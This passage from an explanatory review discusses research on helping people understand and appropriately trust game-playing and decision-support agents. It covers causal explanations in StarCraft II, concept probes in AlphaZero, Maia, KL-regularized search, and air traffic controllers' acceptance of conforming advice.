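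The researchers attribute the poor choices to people's beliefs about the game. Many assume that a player who survives longer will score more, but a bold player can earn far more by hunting blue ghosts, which are worth up to 1,600 points each. A participant could therefore correctly identify the cautious agent and understand its goal, yet still choose it when the aim was a high score.

This resembles the problem that Andrulis and colleagues describe, but in a game whose rules fit on one page. These participants had read the rules, passed a quiz and played the game, but they did not know which strategy works. An expert lacks the same knowledge when an agent's strategy is better than any the expert knows.

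Reward displays, which split the agent's expected reward into types, may support understanding at least as well as counterfactual pictures. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested them together with video summaries of Pac-Man agents. Huber and colleagues (2023) report that participants in that study reached 60 per cent of the maximum score for understanding. They give 50 per cent for their own counterfactual pictures, although the score of 1.65 out of 3 is 55 per cent. The tasks were similar but not identical, so a small difference between the studies means little. Researchers can make counterfactual pictures for an agent that is already trained, whereas reward displays need an agent designed for the purpose.

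### Causal chains in StarCraft II

A causal explanation describes what an action leads to. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) built such explanations for an agent that played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent had four actions, and nine numbers described its situation, including counts of each type of building it had.

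The researchers drew a diagram of how these numbers affect one another and which action causes each effect. Building supply depots makes a larger army possible, for instance, and a larger army can destroy more enemy units and buildings. While the agent trained, their program estimated the size of each effect from the agent's experience. With these estimates, it could predict the agent's next action about 95 per cent of the time in StarCraft II, but only about 57 per cent of the time for a simulated walking robot.

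The program answers "Why did you do that?" by following the links from the action to the agent's goals. A long chain would overwhelm people, so the program gives only the immediate effect and the final goal.

"Why not?" takes another step. Suppose someone asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The program compares the current situation with the one in which a barracks would have been the best choice:

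| | Supply depots | Barracks | Enemy units destroyed | Enemy buildings destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current situation | 1 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Situation that would favour a barracks | 3 | 2 | 10 | 7 |

Only the number of supply depots differs, so the program answers that having more supply depots serves the agent's goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

In an experiment, 120 people in four groups of 30 watched clips of the agent. One group received no explanations, while the other three could ask questions about the clips. Of these three, one learned which variables an action was likely to increase, and two received causal explanations, one simple and the other more detailed. All participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They scored two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong prediction.

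The group given simple causal explanations averaged 10.90 out of 16, and the group given no explanations averaged 8.53 (p = 0.006). The difference is a little more than one extra correct prediction out of eight. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people who had only watched the agent learned very little that helped them predict it. The group given detailed causal explanations averaged 10.20, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups.

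Four of the eight clips called for a kind of reasoning that participants had not yet seen but could work out by combining earlier explanations. They did only slightly worse on these. This is encouraging, because Anderson and colleagues' students did no better than chance when their agent's choice was counter-intuitive. But the StarCraft II clips showed new combinations of familiar causes, and the agent was not using a strategy that people would have thought wrong.

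The participants also rated their confidence in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed. Causal explanations did not significantly raise any of these ratings. The paper's abstract suggests that the explanations improved trust as well as understanding, but its results section does not support this.

The StarCraft II experiment tested only whether trust went up, not whether it was well calibrated, so the resemblance to the split that appeared with the counterfactual pictures may be only superficial. The experiment involved a single agent, and Madumal and colleagues admit that it may not have been a trustworthy player. If so, people who understood the agent better were right not to trust it more.

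It is also unclear whether the participants understood how the agent chose its actions. Researchers supplied the causal diagram, and only the strengths of its links came from the agent's experience. The diagram describes how actions affect the game, which may differ from how the agent's network selects them. The method would give the same sensible explanation for an agent that had learned to build depots because of some irrelevant cue, as long as depots still helped it win.

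### After-action review

All these methods give people information and leave them to decide what to do with it, whereas an after-action review gives them a procedure to follow. Armed forces use these reviews after an exercise to discuss what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to do differently. *After-Action Review for AI* (Dodge et al., 2021) adapts the procedure for people who assess agents trained by reinforcement learning.

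An assessor first considers what the agent is trying to do and predicts what should happen next. They then watch the agent and use an explanation to examine any difference between its behaviour and their prediction. Predicting first matters because people can easily find a sensible reason for almost any action afterwards. It also makes the assessor notice that an action is unfamiliar before the explanation makes it seem obvious.

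In two qualitative studies, participants said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts and reason about the agent logically. When the explanations included the agent's predictions, some participants showed that these predictions were wrong. This partly answers the worry that an agent's predictions only repeat its mistakes, since a person can check them against what happens. But this check works only when the outcome arrives during the review, so a supervisor who had to accept or reject move 37 at once could not have used it.

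The studies were not designed to measure whether the procedure gives people better-calibrated trust. A person who follows it may notice more faults, but working methodically may also make them more confident in a wrong conclusion.

### Why trust may not follow understanding

An observer can understand an agent's aims without knowing how well it achieves them. Most of the tests described here measure whether people can identify those aims or predict the agent's next action. Calibrated trust also requires knowing how often that action turns out badly. Of Andrulis and colleagues' requirements, risk and the fit between model and situation are the most relevant to this, and none of these explanations gave people an estimate of either.

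Questionnaires about trust can also miss an improvement or mistake a change for one. Suppose a supervisor accepts 70 per cent of an agent's sound decisions and 70 per cent of its bad ones, and an explanation changes these rates:

| | Sound decisions accepted | Bad decisions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 70% | 70% |
| After a merely persuasive explanation | 90% | 90% |
| After an informative explanation | 90% | 30% |

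These numbers are invented, but they show why the amount of trust is a poor measure. The persuasive explanation increases trust the most but leaves the supervisor no better at recognising errors. If most of the agent's decisions are bad, the informative explanation will lower overall acceptance, and a study that measured success by increased trust would count that as a failure.

People's own impressions cannot replace such a test. People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy in the experiments with Ms. Pac-Man and Frogger, or in Towers and colleagues' 2025 test of whether people could identify agents' goals. In the counterfactual study, the people who understood the agents best were not the most satisfied.

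Sequeira and Gervasio describe a study by Huang and colleagues that came closer to measuring calibration. Participants saw two Pong agents, one trained for much longer than the other, in "critical states", where one action is much more valuable than the others. They then said whether they trusted each agent and whether they would take control from it in particular situations. Seeing the critical states led them to trust each agent to an appropriate degree.

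People judged agents better in this study and in the experiments with policy summaries, all of which showed them how the agents behaved when the choice of action mattered. Counterfactual pictures and causal chains mainly explained the agents' reasons. In *GANterfactual-RL*, even the control group saw situations selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, so the counterfactual pictures had to improve on a method that already helps people choose between agents. This may be another reason why the pictures made no difference to which agents people chose.

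Showing observers well-chosen clips of an agent's behaviour may not be enough when its strategy is unfamiliar. Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man studies could see a ghost catch her and knew that this was bad. A HIGHLIGHTS clip ends ten steps after the important moment, but the benefits of move 37 emerged gradually over the rest of the game. A professional watching such a clip would have seen a stone on the fifth line, a few replies and no evidence that the move was good. To judge the move before its benefits appeared, they would have needed to know something AlphaGo had learned about Go that they had not.

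## Teaching people the agent's concepts, or training the agent to act more like people

Explanations give an observer information about an agent without changing how the agent plays. Researchers have also tried to raise cognitive congruence itself, either by teaching people what the agent has learned or by building agents that stay closer to human moves, expectations or concepts. A professional who had learned the right concept might understand a move like AlphaGo's move 37, whereas a more humanlike agent would probably never play it.

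### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

Teaching is easier when teacher and pupil already share some ideas. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for such ideas in the chess version of AlphaZero, which learned by self-play without seeing any human games. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, was one of the researchers.

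They defined a concept as any function that turns a chess position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complicated ones score how freely the pieces can move or how safe the king is. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose developers had written such scores by hand. The researchers added 116 of their own, for features such as pawn structure and pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one.

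AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 successive blocks, each of which produces 16,384 numbers called activations. The researchers trained a simple model, called a probe, to estimate a concept's value from the activations of one block:

ĉ = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and ĉ is the estimate. Training penalised large weights, so each probe used only a small part of the activations. This restriction matters because a more powerful probe might compute the concept on its own from the position of the pieces, and its success would then reveal little about AlphaZero.

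The researchers scored the probes on positions from human games that they had kept out of training:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the true value and c̄ is its average. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For example, if the true values in three positions are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe estimates 1.5, 2 and 2.5, r² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers in place of a concept.

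Many human concepts were much easier to estimate from the trained network than from the raw board. After 64,000 of the million training steps, r² for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was above 0.75 by the tenth block. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and their accuracy rose from block to block. The network therefore seems to take some account of the opponent's next move before the search begins. A second training run gave very similar results.

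The probes did badly on several concepts that concern pawns, including the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to the restriction on the probes' weights, because a position usually contains many pawns. The probes' estimates of the material balance between the two sides became less accurate in the later blocks of the trained network. The network may use this information early and then discard it, or store it in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

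Some of the probe's errors had an understandable cause. In the 12 positions where it most overestimated White's chances compared with Stockfish, White could take Black's queen, often partway through a queen exchange. Stockfish's search follows such exchanges to the end, so its evaluation doesn't have to account for the capture. AlphaZero's search may stop partway, so its network has to judge the unfinished exchange. McGrath and colleagues call this a "difference of opinion" between the two programs.

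A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that AlphaZero uses it. The network might instead represent something that usually accompanies the concept. Researchers could test this by changing one concept and nothing else, but in chess that is often impossible. For example, if a player cannot move their queen without exposing the king to check, there may be no way to remove the opponent's chance to capture the queen without changing several other features of the position.

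Finding human chess concepts in AlphaZero with probes is more direct evidence of shared representations than anything an observer could infer from its moves, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero combines those concepts as a person would. Probes can also find only the concepts that researchers think to look for, so they miss any that AlphaZero has learned and chess players don't know.

### Extracting concepts that people lack

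In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's chess for that missing knowledge. They give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of machine knowledge that people lacked. Several of them had worked on the earlier study, and the final version of their paper appeared in PNAS in 2025.

They begin with AlphaZero's search, which compares many lines of play from a position. Suppose AlphaZero prefers one line and rates another clearly worse. There may be some quality, such as the activity of the pieces, that the better line has more of. The researchers represent this quality as a direction in the network, which is a list of numbers, v, with one entry for each activation. They require that

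v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

where z⁺(t) holds the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻(t) those after t moves of the worse line. The product v · z measures how much of the quality is present. If AlphaZero's plan is to prevent something, the inequality points the other way. The method compares the preferred line with several worse ones and favours a v with few entries other than zero, so that each concept depends on only a few activations. It ignores pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, since the choice between those may be arbitrary.

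The method doesn't require anyone to name a concept in advance, but it finds a great many directions. Most of them are useless, so Schut and colleagues filter them in two ways.

One filter tests whether a concept is teachable. The researchers collect prototypes of the concept, which are positions where the same direction separates AlphaZero's preferred line from worse ones. They train a weaker network that does not yet know the concept on some of the prototypes, then test it on others. If the network improves more than it would with unrelated training material, the concept carries useful information. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

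The other filter tests for novelty. The researchers feed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games into the network, and find the main directions in which the activations vary for each set. They then check which set of directions can reproduce the concept more accurately:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢmᵢ‖²

The directions hᵢ come from human games and the directions mᵢ from AlphaZero's, and the multipliers βᵢ and γᵢ minimise each error. A positive result means AlphaZero's games account for the concept better than the human games do. This filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. At these rates, about 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

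"Novel" here means absent from grandmasters' games as AlphaZero's network represents them. A concept may therefore count as novel because strong players know it but rarely use it, or because the network represents it poorly, having seldom met it in AlphaZero's own games. The filter makes it more likely that a concept is new to people, but only a test with people can show whether they can learn it.

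Schut and colleagues (2025) give an example in which White's queen and rook are ready to attack a weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and begins to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but AlphaZero evaluates it as the only way for White to keep the advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

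### The test with four grandmasters

Four of the world's best grandmasters, among them current and former world champions, took part in the test. They first solved puzzles made from the prototypes without help. Then they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those same puzzles. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues counted how often their answers agreed with AlphaZero's:

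| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and their unweighted average rose from 24 to about 47 per cent. Their comments showed that they understood and appreciated many of AlphaZero's plans. This is impressive because players at this level have studied chess intensively since childhood and have used computers throughout their careers.

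The test was too small to show how well the method works in general. The percentages correspond to 12 or 16 puzzles in each round, so the fourth player's improvement amounts to a single puzzle. The test also had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles or on randomly chosen AlphaZero moves. After a few examples, a grandmaster might notice that the obvious attacking move is usually wrong in this experiment and look for a quiet one instead. That would raise the score even if the player had not learned the concept being taught. The puzzles after teaching may also have been easier, which is hard to rule out with so few.

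The scoring matters even more for trust, because an answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero. The researchers also chose puzzle positions in which they believed AlphaZero was right. Players could therefore learn to agree with it more often, but they got no practice in recognising its mistakes. Using the same procedure with KataGo might teach players its misjudgement of ring-shaped groups along with its good ideas, because both are part of how the network evaluates a position. The teachability filter would not necessarily remove the misjudgement, since a student network can also learn errors.

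Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero differ mainly in when they apply concepts. Human players learn which ideas usually suit which positions, and so tend not to consider others. AlphaZero formed its own links between positions and concepts. Many of the new concepts combined familiar ideas in ways that break traditional principles, as in the queen's retreat. If this is typical, people trying to understand a strange strategy may need to learn fewer new ideas than one might expect, but unlearn a good deal about when familiar ones apply.

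### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

Go players have been learning from superhuman programs on a much larger scale, without a method for extracting concepts. Strong programs have been freely available since 2017, with displays that show players the program's preferred moves and their estimated chances of winning.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one a strong Go program would choose. For example, if the program's move would give a player a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's own move gives 50 per cent, the player's move is two percentage points worse. The comparisons involved 58 billion alternative game patterns.

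Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more novel moves, meaning moves not previously recorded in the same situation, and these became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs led players to give up traditional strategies and explore.

*Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025) disputes this conclusion, arguing from the same data that Go programs have had very little effect on human performance. Its author is a competitive Go player who writes under a pen name and uses the programs to practise and review games. The two views are close, because even a tiny average improvement is statistically significant across millions of moves. The question is whether the improvement is large enough to matter in a game.

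These measures also can't distinguish understanding from memory. A professional who has memorised a program's opening will score nearly perfectly when rated by a similar program, for as long as the game follows that opening. Likewise, a move that no professional has played counts as novel even if the player copied it from KataGo. Shin and colleagues' results show that human play changed and, as rated by a program, improved, but not that players learned the programs' concepts.

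Recent reporting suggests that many Go players have not learned the programs' concepts. Michelle Kim's 2026 report for MIT Technology Review, *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*, describes players who train to replicate the programs' moves as closely as possible, "even when the machine's thinking remains mysterious to them". Lee Sedol, who retired three years after AlphaGo defeated him, told Kim that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art".

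According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, a summary of the same report, the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo chooses the program's highest-rated move more than 37 per cent of the time. This figure is hard to interpret, because many positions have several moves of almost equal value and a strong player would sometimes pick the highest-rated one anyway. Digital Watch also notes that players and fans find the new openings repetitive. That is compatible with the rise in novelty, since professionals can all replace the old patterns with the same new ones.

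In *알파고 10년, 바둑과 AI시대를 바꾼 시간*, a report by the South Korean newspaper Asia Today on an event for AlphaGo's tenth anniversary, Shin recalls that he used to play aggressively. He then watched programs that played only to win, found their moves creative and tried to become more like them. But he thinks players should not give up their own style to do so.

*How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, an online essay, is more pessimistic. It argues that clicking on a program's brilliant moves does not help players absorb the ideas behind them, and that people underestimate how lost they will be once the answer is no longer on the screen. A reader of the essay describes the same problem in chess, where players memorise long computer lines and flounder as soon as an opponent deviates from those lines. These are personal observations, and players who do understand the moves may have less reason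 to write about it.

Someone who copies a program's move without understanding it shares the program's behaviour but not its reasoning. This causes little trouble during preparation at home, because the player can check every move with the program. In a game, the opponent may reply with a move the program rated too low to show, and the player then has to continue a plan without knowing its purpose. Professionals' willingness to play unfamiliar moves is strong evidence that they rely on the programs, but much weaker evidence that they could tell when a program is wrong.

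### Maia and the prediction of human moves

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes Maia, a chess program built to play more like people. Maia has the same kind of network as AlphaZero but learned from human games on an online chess site. It was trained only to match the human move, whereas AlphaGo's policy network learned to imitate people as a first step towards beating them.

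Maia has nine versions, each trained on about 12 million games between players of similar strength. The weakest players had ratings of around 1100, typical of weak club or casual players, and the strongest around 1900. Maia plays the move its network considers most probable. It does not search ahead, because doing so would make it find moves that players at the level it imitates miss.

Maia matched between about 46 and 52 per cent of human moves, depending on the version and on whose moves it had to predict. Each version predicted best for players close to the level it had trained on. Stockfish matched roughly 33 to 41 per cent, even when the researchers weakened it by restricting its search. A weakened engine still doesn't play like a weak person, because it calculates perfectly a short way ahead and not at all beyond that, while a person might overlook a simple threat but sense that an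 attack is promising.

Training an agent to act more like people makes it play less well. Maia is far weaker than AlphaZero, and it repeats mistakes that many of the players it learned from have in common. It can still be stronger than the average player in its training games. For example, if six out of ten players find the right move and the other four each make a different blunder, a program that always chooses the most popular move will be right every time.

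McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained networks to predict when a person is about to make a serious mistake. A tutor or teammate could use these predictions to decide when to offer help, which an agent that expects its partner to play perfectly cannot do. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input, so its predictions change more consistently from one skill level to the next.

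### Search with a penalty for unhuman moves

Most operators would not accept an agent as weak as Maia in exchange for familiar behaviour. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, keep the search but penalise it for departing from human play. Their starting point is a policy τ that imitates people. They look for a new policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

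Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · log [ π(a) / τ(a) ]

The first sum is the average value of the moves that π chooses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far π departs from the human policy. It is zero when the two are identical, and grows quickly when π often plays moves that people almost never play. The constant λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. For fixed values Q, the best policy is

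π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

so the agent multiplies the human probability of each move by a factor that grows with the move's value, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The invented moves from the account of AlphaGo's search show how this works. Move A was natural, with a human probability of 0.30 and a value of 0.52. Move B was one that hardly anybody would play, with a probability of 0.0001 and a value of 0.56. Suppose there is also a move C, which people play occasionally, with a probability of 0.03 and a value of 0.54. If these are the only moves that matter, the agent plays them with the following probabilities:

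| λ | A (natural) | C (occasional) | B (almost unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 11% | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| 0.005 | 13% | 73% | 13% |
| 0.002 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The agent plays much like a person when the penalty is strong, and plays the best move it can find, however strange, when the penalty is very weak. In between, it mostly picks C, an improvement human players would recognise. The penalty depends on how rare a move is, not why it is rare, so the agent treats a brilliant discovery and a beginner's blunder alike until the difference in their value is large enough to matter.

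AlphaGo's search already contained a mild form of this preference, because its bonus term favoured moves with a high prior. Jacob and colleagues used this kind of search in chess and Go with a network trained on human games. The combination played more strongly than the network alone and predicted human moves more accurately. This makes sense because strong players also look ahead, and a program that only imitates their first instincts will miss moves they find by calculation.

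The researchers also developed a new algorithm, piKL-hedge, for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time and have to guess one another's plans. In the version without negotiation, it predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and played substantially better. They extended the method to Hanabi too, where a partner who departs from human conventions can do more harm than good.

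So designers can, at least up to a point, make an agent both strong and similar to people. But these results compare the restrained search with imitation. Measuring what restraint loses in discoveries requires a comparison with an agent that searches freely. Jacob and colleagues also measured resemblance by how well the agents predicted human moves, which does not measure trust. An agent that matches people in most positions may still surprise its partner in the few where the partner most needs to anticipate it.

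### Planning for what the observer expects

An action can also be unexpected because the observer lacks a fact. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University studies robots that plan with two models of the task, their own and an estimate of what the observer believes. A plan is explicable if the observer would expect it. If the robot has good reason to choose a different plan, it can explain the relevant differences between the models so that the observer comes to expect that plan.

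Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the robot weigh these options while it plans. In simplified form, it chooses the plan and explanation with the lowest total of

number of facts to explain + α · extra cost of the plan

where the extra cost is how much worse the plan is than the robot's best one, and α (alpha) sets how much that matters compared with a longer explanation. Any plan it considers must be one that the observer would regard as best after hearing the explanation.

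Suppose a robot is searching a damaged building, and its supervisor has an old floor plan. The robot's fastest route depends on three changes that the supervisor does not know about. The robot can take that route and explain all three, take the slow route that the supervisor expects and explain nothing, or find a compromise:

| Route | Facts to explain | Extra minutes | Total if α = 0.1 | Total if α = 1 | Total if α = 5 |
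|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by the supervisor | 0 | 6 | 0.6 | 6 | 30 |
| Compromise | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 6 |
| Best for the robot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A robot that puts little weight on time takes the expected route, and one that puts great weight on it takes the fastest route and explains everything. These numbers are invented. Chakraborti and colleagues demonstrated their method with a robot on a search and reconnaissance task and an external supervisor, and report that studies with people supported its usefulness. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) combines the two ideas in one framework, in which the robot's plan can include actions that inform the observer.

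This approach lets the designer set an explicit limit, suited to the job, on how much performance the robot gives up to be understood. The robot can keep a strategy it has discovered as long as the strategy doesn't take too much explaining. The approach is difficult to apply to learned agents because the robot's planner needs an explicit model of the task and must be able to list how it differs from the supervisor's model. AlphaGo could not have explained move 37 by listing such differences, because it and Lee had the same information about the rules and the position of every stone. Lee lacked AlphaGo's evaluation of the resulting positions, which existed only as millions of weights.

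### Agents restricted to readable concepts

Designers can avoid that difficulty by restricting the agent to concepts people understand. Delfosse and colleagues build Atari agents this way. A program first detects the objects on the screen, then calculates properties and relations that a person can interpret, such as an object's speed or the distance between the player and a ladder. The part of the agent that chooses actions receives only these numbers, and the researchers can convert its policy into a set of rules. In Pong, a rule might move the paddle up when the ball is above it.

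These agents scored about as well as ordinary deep agents on the few games that Delfosse and colleagues tested, so the restriction need not lower scores much when the list of concepts suits the game. Agents of this kind also lost the least performance when Blüml and colleagues altered the games.

The greatest benefit of readable concepts is that people can correct the agent, as Delfosse and colleagues did by removing the opponent's paddle from their Pong agent's inputs. A network that takes only pixels as input has no separate concept of an opponent to remove. But the Pong agent had learned to use the paddle as a shortcut even though all its concepts were ones that any player understands. Readable concepts let someone who inspects the agent's rules discover what it relies on, but they do not make it reason as a person would.

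Making the list of concepts also takes work, and somebody has to know what belongs on it. This is manageable for Pong, which has two paddles and a ball. Go players use ideas such as influence and good shape that nobody has defined precisely enough for a program to calculate. If a list leaves out something important, the agent can learn only a poor substitute for it.

Such a list would rule out any strategy that depends on a concept people do not have. It would still allow new combinations of familiar concepts, which are mostly what Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero. A concept-based chess agent might therefore discover something like the queen's retreat, and people could see which familiar ideas it had combined.

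### Trust against discovery

The case for more humanlike agents is strongest where people have to act on what the agent does. Hanabi partners need to interpret each other's hints correctly, and in some experiments air traffic controllers were more willing to accept solutions that resembled their own. A slightly better action helps little if a partner misunderstands it or an operator overrides it. Suppose an unfamiliar agent's decisions succeed 95 per cent of the time, but the operator cannot tell the good ones from the bad and accepts only half. If the operator's own method, used for the rest, succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the overall success rate is 87.5 per cent. A humanlike agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would do better if the operator always accepted its decisions.

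However, people often use learned agents because human methods are not good enough. An agent that never departs from those methods can at best apply them more consistently. It may also copy human errors, as Maia is designed to do. AlphaGo Zero surpassed its predecessors without learning from human games. A strong penalty on unfamiliar moves would have kept AlphaGo from playing move 37, which gave professionals a reason to question their beliefs about the fifth line.

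People can also trust an agent too much because it plays like a person, since familiar moves suggest familiar reasoning. Maia's training rewards it for predicting a person's move, not for sharing the person's reasons, so humanlike agents need tests in unusual situations as much as agents with unfamiliar strategies do.

Giving up some of an agent's discoveries to make it more predictable makes more sense when people can't check a strange decision before acting on it. Chess players preparing for a tournament have days to study a surprising move, and a mistake does no harm until they play it, so they gain most from an unrestricted program. A pilot or a controller may have only seconds, so a program whose actions are easy to anticipate is more useful to them.

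Designers can also run a humanlike policy beside an unrestricted one and use it only to estimate how surprising people will find each decision. AlphaGo's policy network probably provided such an estimate for move 37. If the humanlike policy gives a decision a low probability, the system could offer an explanation or ask for a second opinion. Someone would still have to find out which surprising decisions are mistakes, because AlphaGo's poor moves in game 4 looked strange too.

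## What has been tried with professional operators

Most participants in the game experiments were students, hobby players or paid volunteers, and choosing the wrong Pac-Man agent cost them a few cents at most. Air traffic controllers, grid operators and fighter pilots are responsible for what happens when they follow a machine's advice, which may conflict with habits they have formed over years of work. Researchers have studied all three occupations. Some studies asked professionals to judge advice from a fictitious machine, while others tested working agents with a formula in place of the human operator.

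### Strategic conformance in air traffic control

En-route air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft at the same altitude at least five nautical miles apart. Two aircraft on course to pass closer than this are in conflict, and the controller changes the course, speed or altitude of one or both. Several solutions are usually safe. A program can find the shortest one, but a controller may reject it because they would have solved the conflict differently.

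*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis based on work with Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn, examines this problem. Strategic conformance is the degree to which a machine's behaviour and apparent way of working match the operator's. It is a narrower idea than the Air Force researchers' cognitive congruence because the way of working only has to appear to match, so a machine can conform without representing the problem as the operator does.

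Earlier projects had tried to build controllers' rules of thumb into decision aids, but could not guarantee that the advice matched what a particular controller would do. Westin, Borst and Hilburn got round this by using no algorithm at all:

1. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute traffic scenarios. Each conflict came up four times, with the map rotated and the waypoints renamed so that nobody would recognise it.
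2. The researchers recorded which aircraft each controller chose, whether they changed its course or speed, and in which direction.
3. About three weeks later, the same controllers faced the conflicts again with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict in a different but workable way.
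4. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice.

The controllers reported afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions. They still accepted them more often than their colleagues' solutions, and more quickly:

| Condition | Advice accepted | Average response time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own solution | 75.0% | 4.9 |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 |
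| Busy traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 |
| Lighter traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 |

Busy traffic raised acceptance about as much as conformance did. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. An operator who has no time to think may follow a system they would otherwise question, so acceptance is a poor measure of trust.

The experiment shows that professionals favour solutions like their own, but it was a mild test of unfamiliarity. The "unfamiliar" advice was still human, because it came from another controller at the same centre. The researchers had also told everyone that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. Controllers could therefore reject advice as a matter of taste, without having to decide whether a strange proposal was dangerous. Most of them were also fairly new to the job, with an average of two and a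 half years' experience.

These acceptance rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier comparison between an unfamiliar agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time, a humanlike one that succeeds 90 per cent and an operator who succeeds 80 per cent alone. If the operator accepts 56.6 per cent of the unfamiliar agent's decisions, the overall success rate is about 88.5 per cent. With the humanlike agent and 75 per cent acceptance, it is 87.5 per cent. At the Shannon acceptance rates, conformance would not quite make up for a success rate five percentage points lower. This assumes that operators accept good and bad decisions at the same rate, which the experiment could not test because it included no bad decisions.

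### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Surprisingly, controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions, 64 out of 256. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a web page about the follow-up project, gives the number as 61. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested possible reasons for these rejections with 14 more controllers.

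One possible reason was a bias against machines. Five experienced controllers received advice that they were told came from either a colleague or a program. In questionnaires they preferred the human adviser, but they did not accept the human's advice more often. Five people are too few to rule out a small bias. These professionals also showed the gap between what people say about a machine and how they use it.

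Another possibility was the display, which in all these experiments was a diagram around the selected aircraft that marked which courses would lead to a conflict. Nine trainees used either this diagram or a richer version that also showed how the two aircraft's speeds and courses were related. They understood the richer version better and changed aircraft speeds more often when using it. A controller's preferred solution therefore depends partly on how the screen presents the problem. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016) also reports that the trainees accepted their own solutions slightly more often than other people's, but the difference was not significant.

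The best-supported explanation is that controllers are not entirely consistent. Westin compared the solutions each controller chose when the same conflict was repeated. Controllers usually made the same broad choices, such as whether to pass one aircraft in front of or behind the other and whether to move one aircraft or both, but they were inconsistent about whether to turn left or right and how far. A controller may therefore not want an exact copy of their earlier solution. A designer who wants a conforming system should copy the broad choices and leave the direction and size of the turn open.

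Westin also warns that a conforming system can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how reliable it is. Conformance attracts designers because it has this effect, but the same effect could make trust less well calibrated.

### MAHALO

The European MAHALO project, which ran until 2022, replaced the pretend machine with machine learning. It varied both conformance and transparency, and used four labels for the combinations. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* calls a system that does strange things for understandable reasons "Peculiar AI", and one that does them for reasons nobody understands "Stupid AI". AlphaGo's move 37 would have counted as "Stupid AI" here, which shows how easily people treat an action they can't explain as a bad one.

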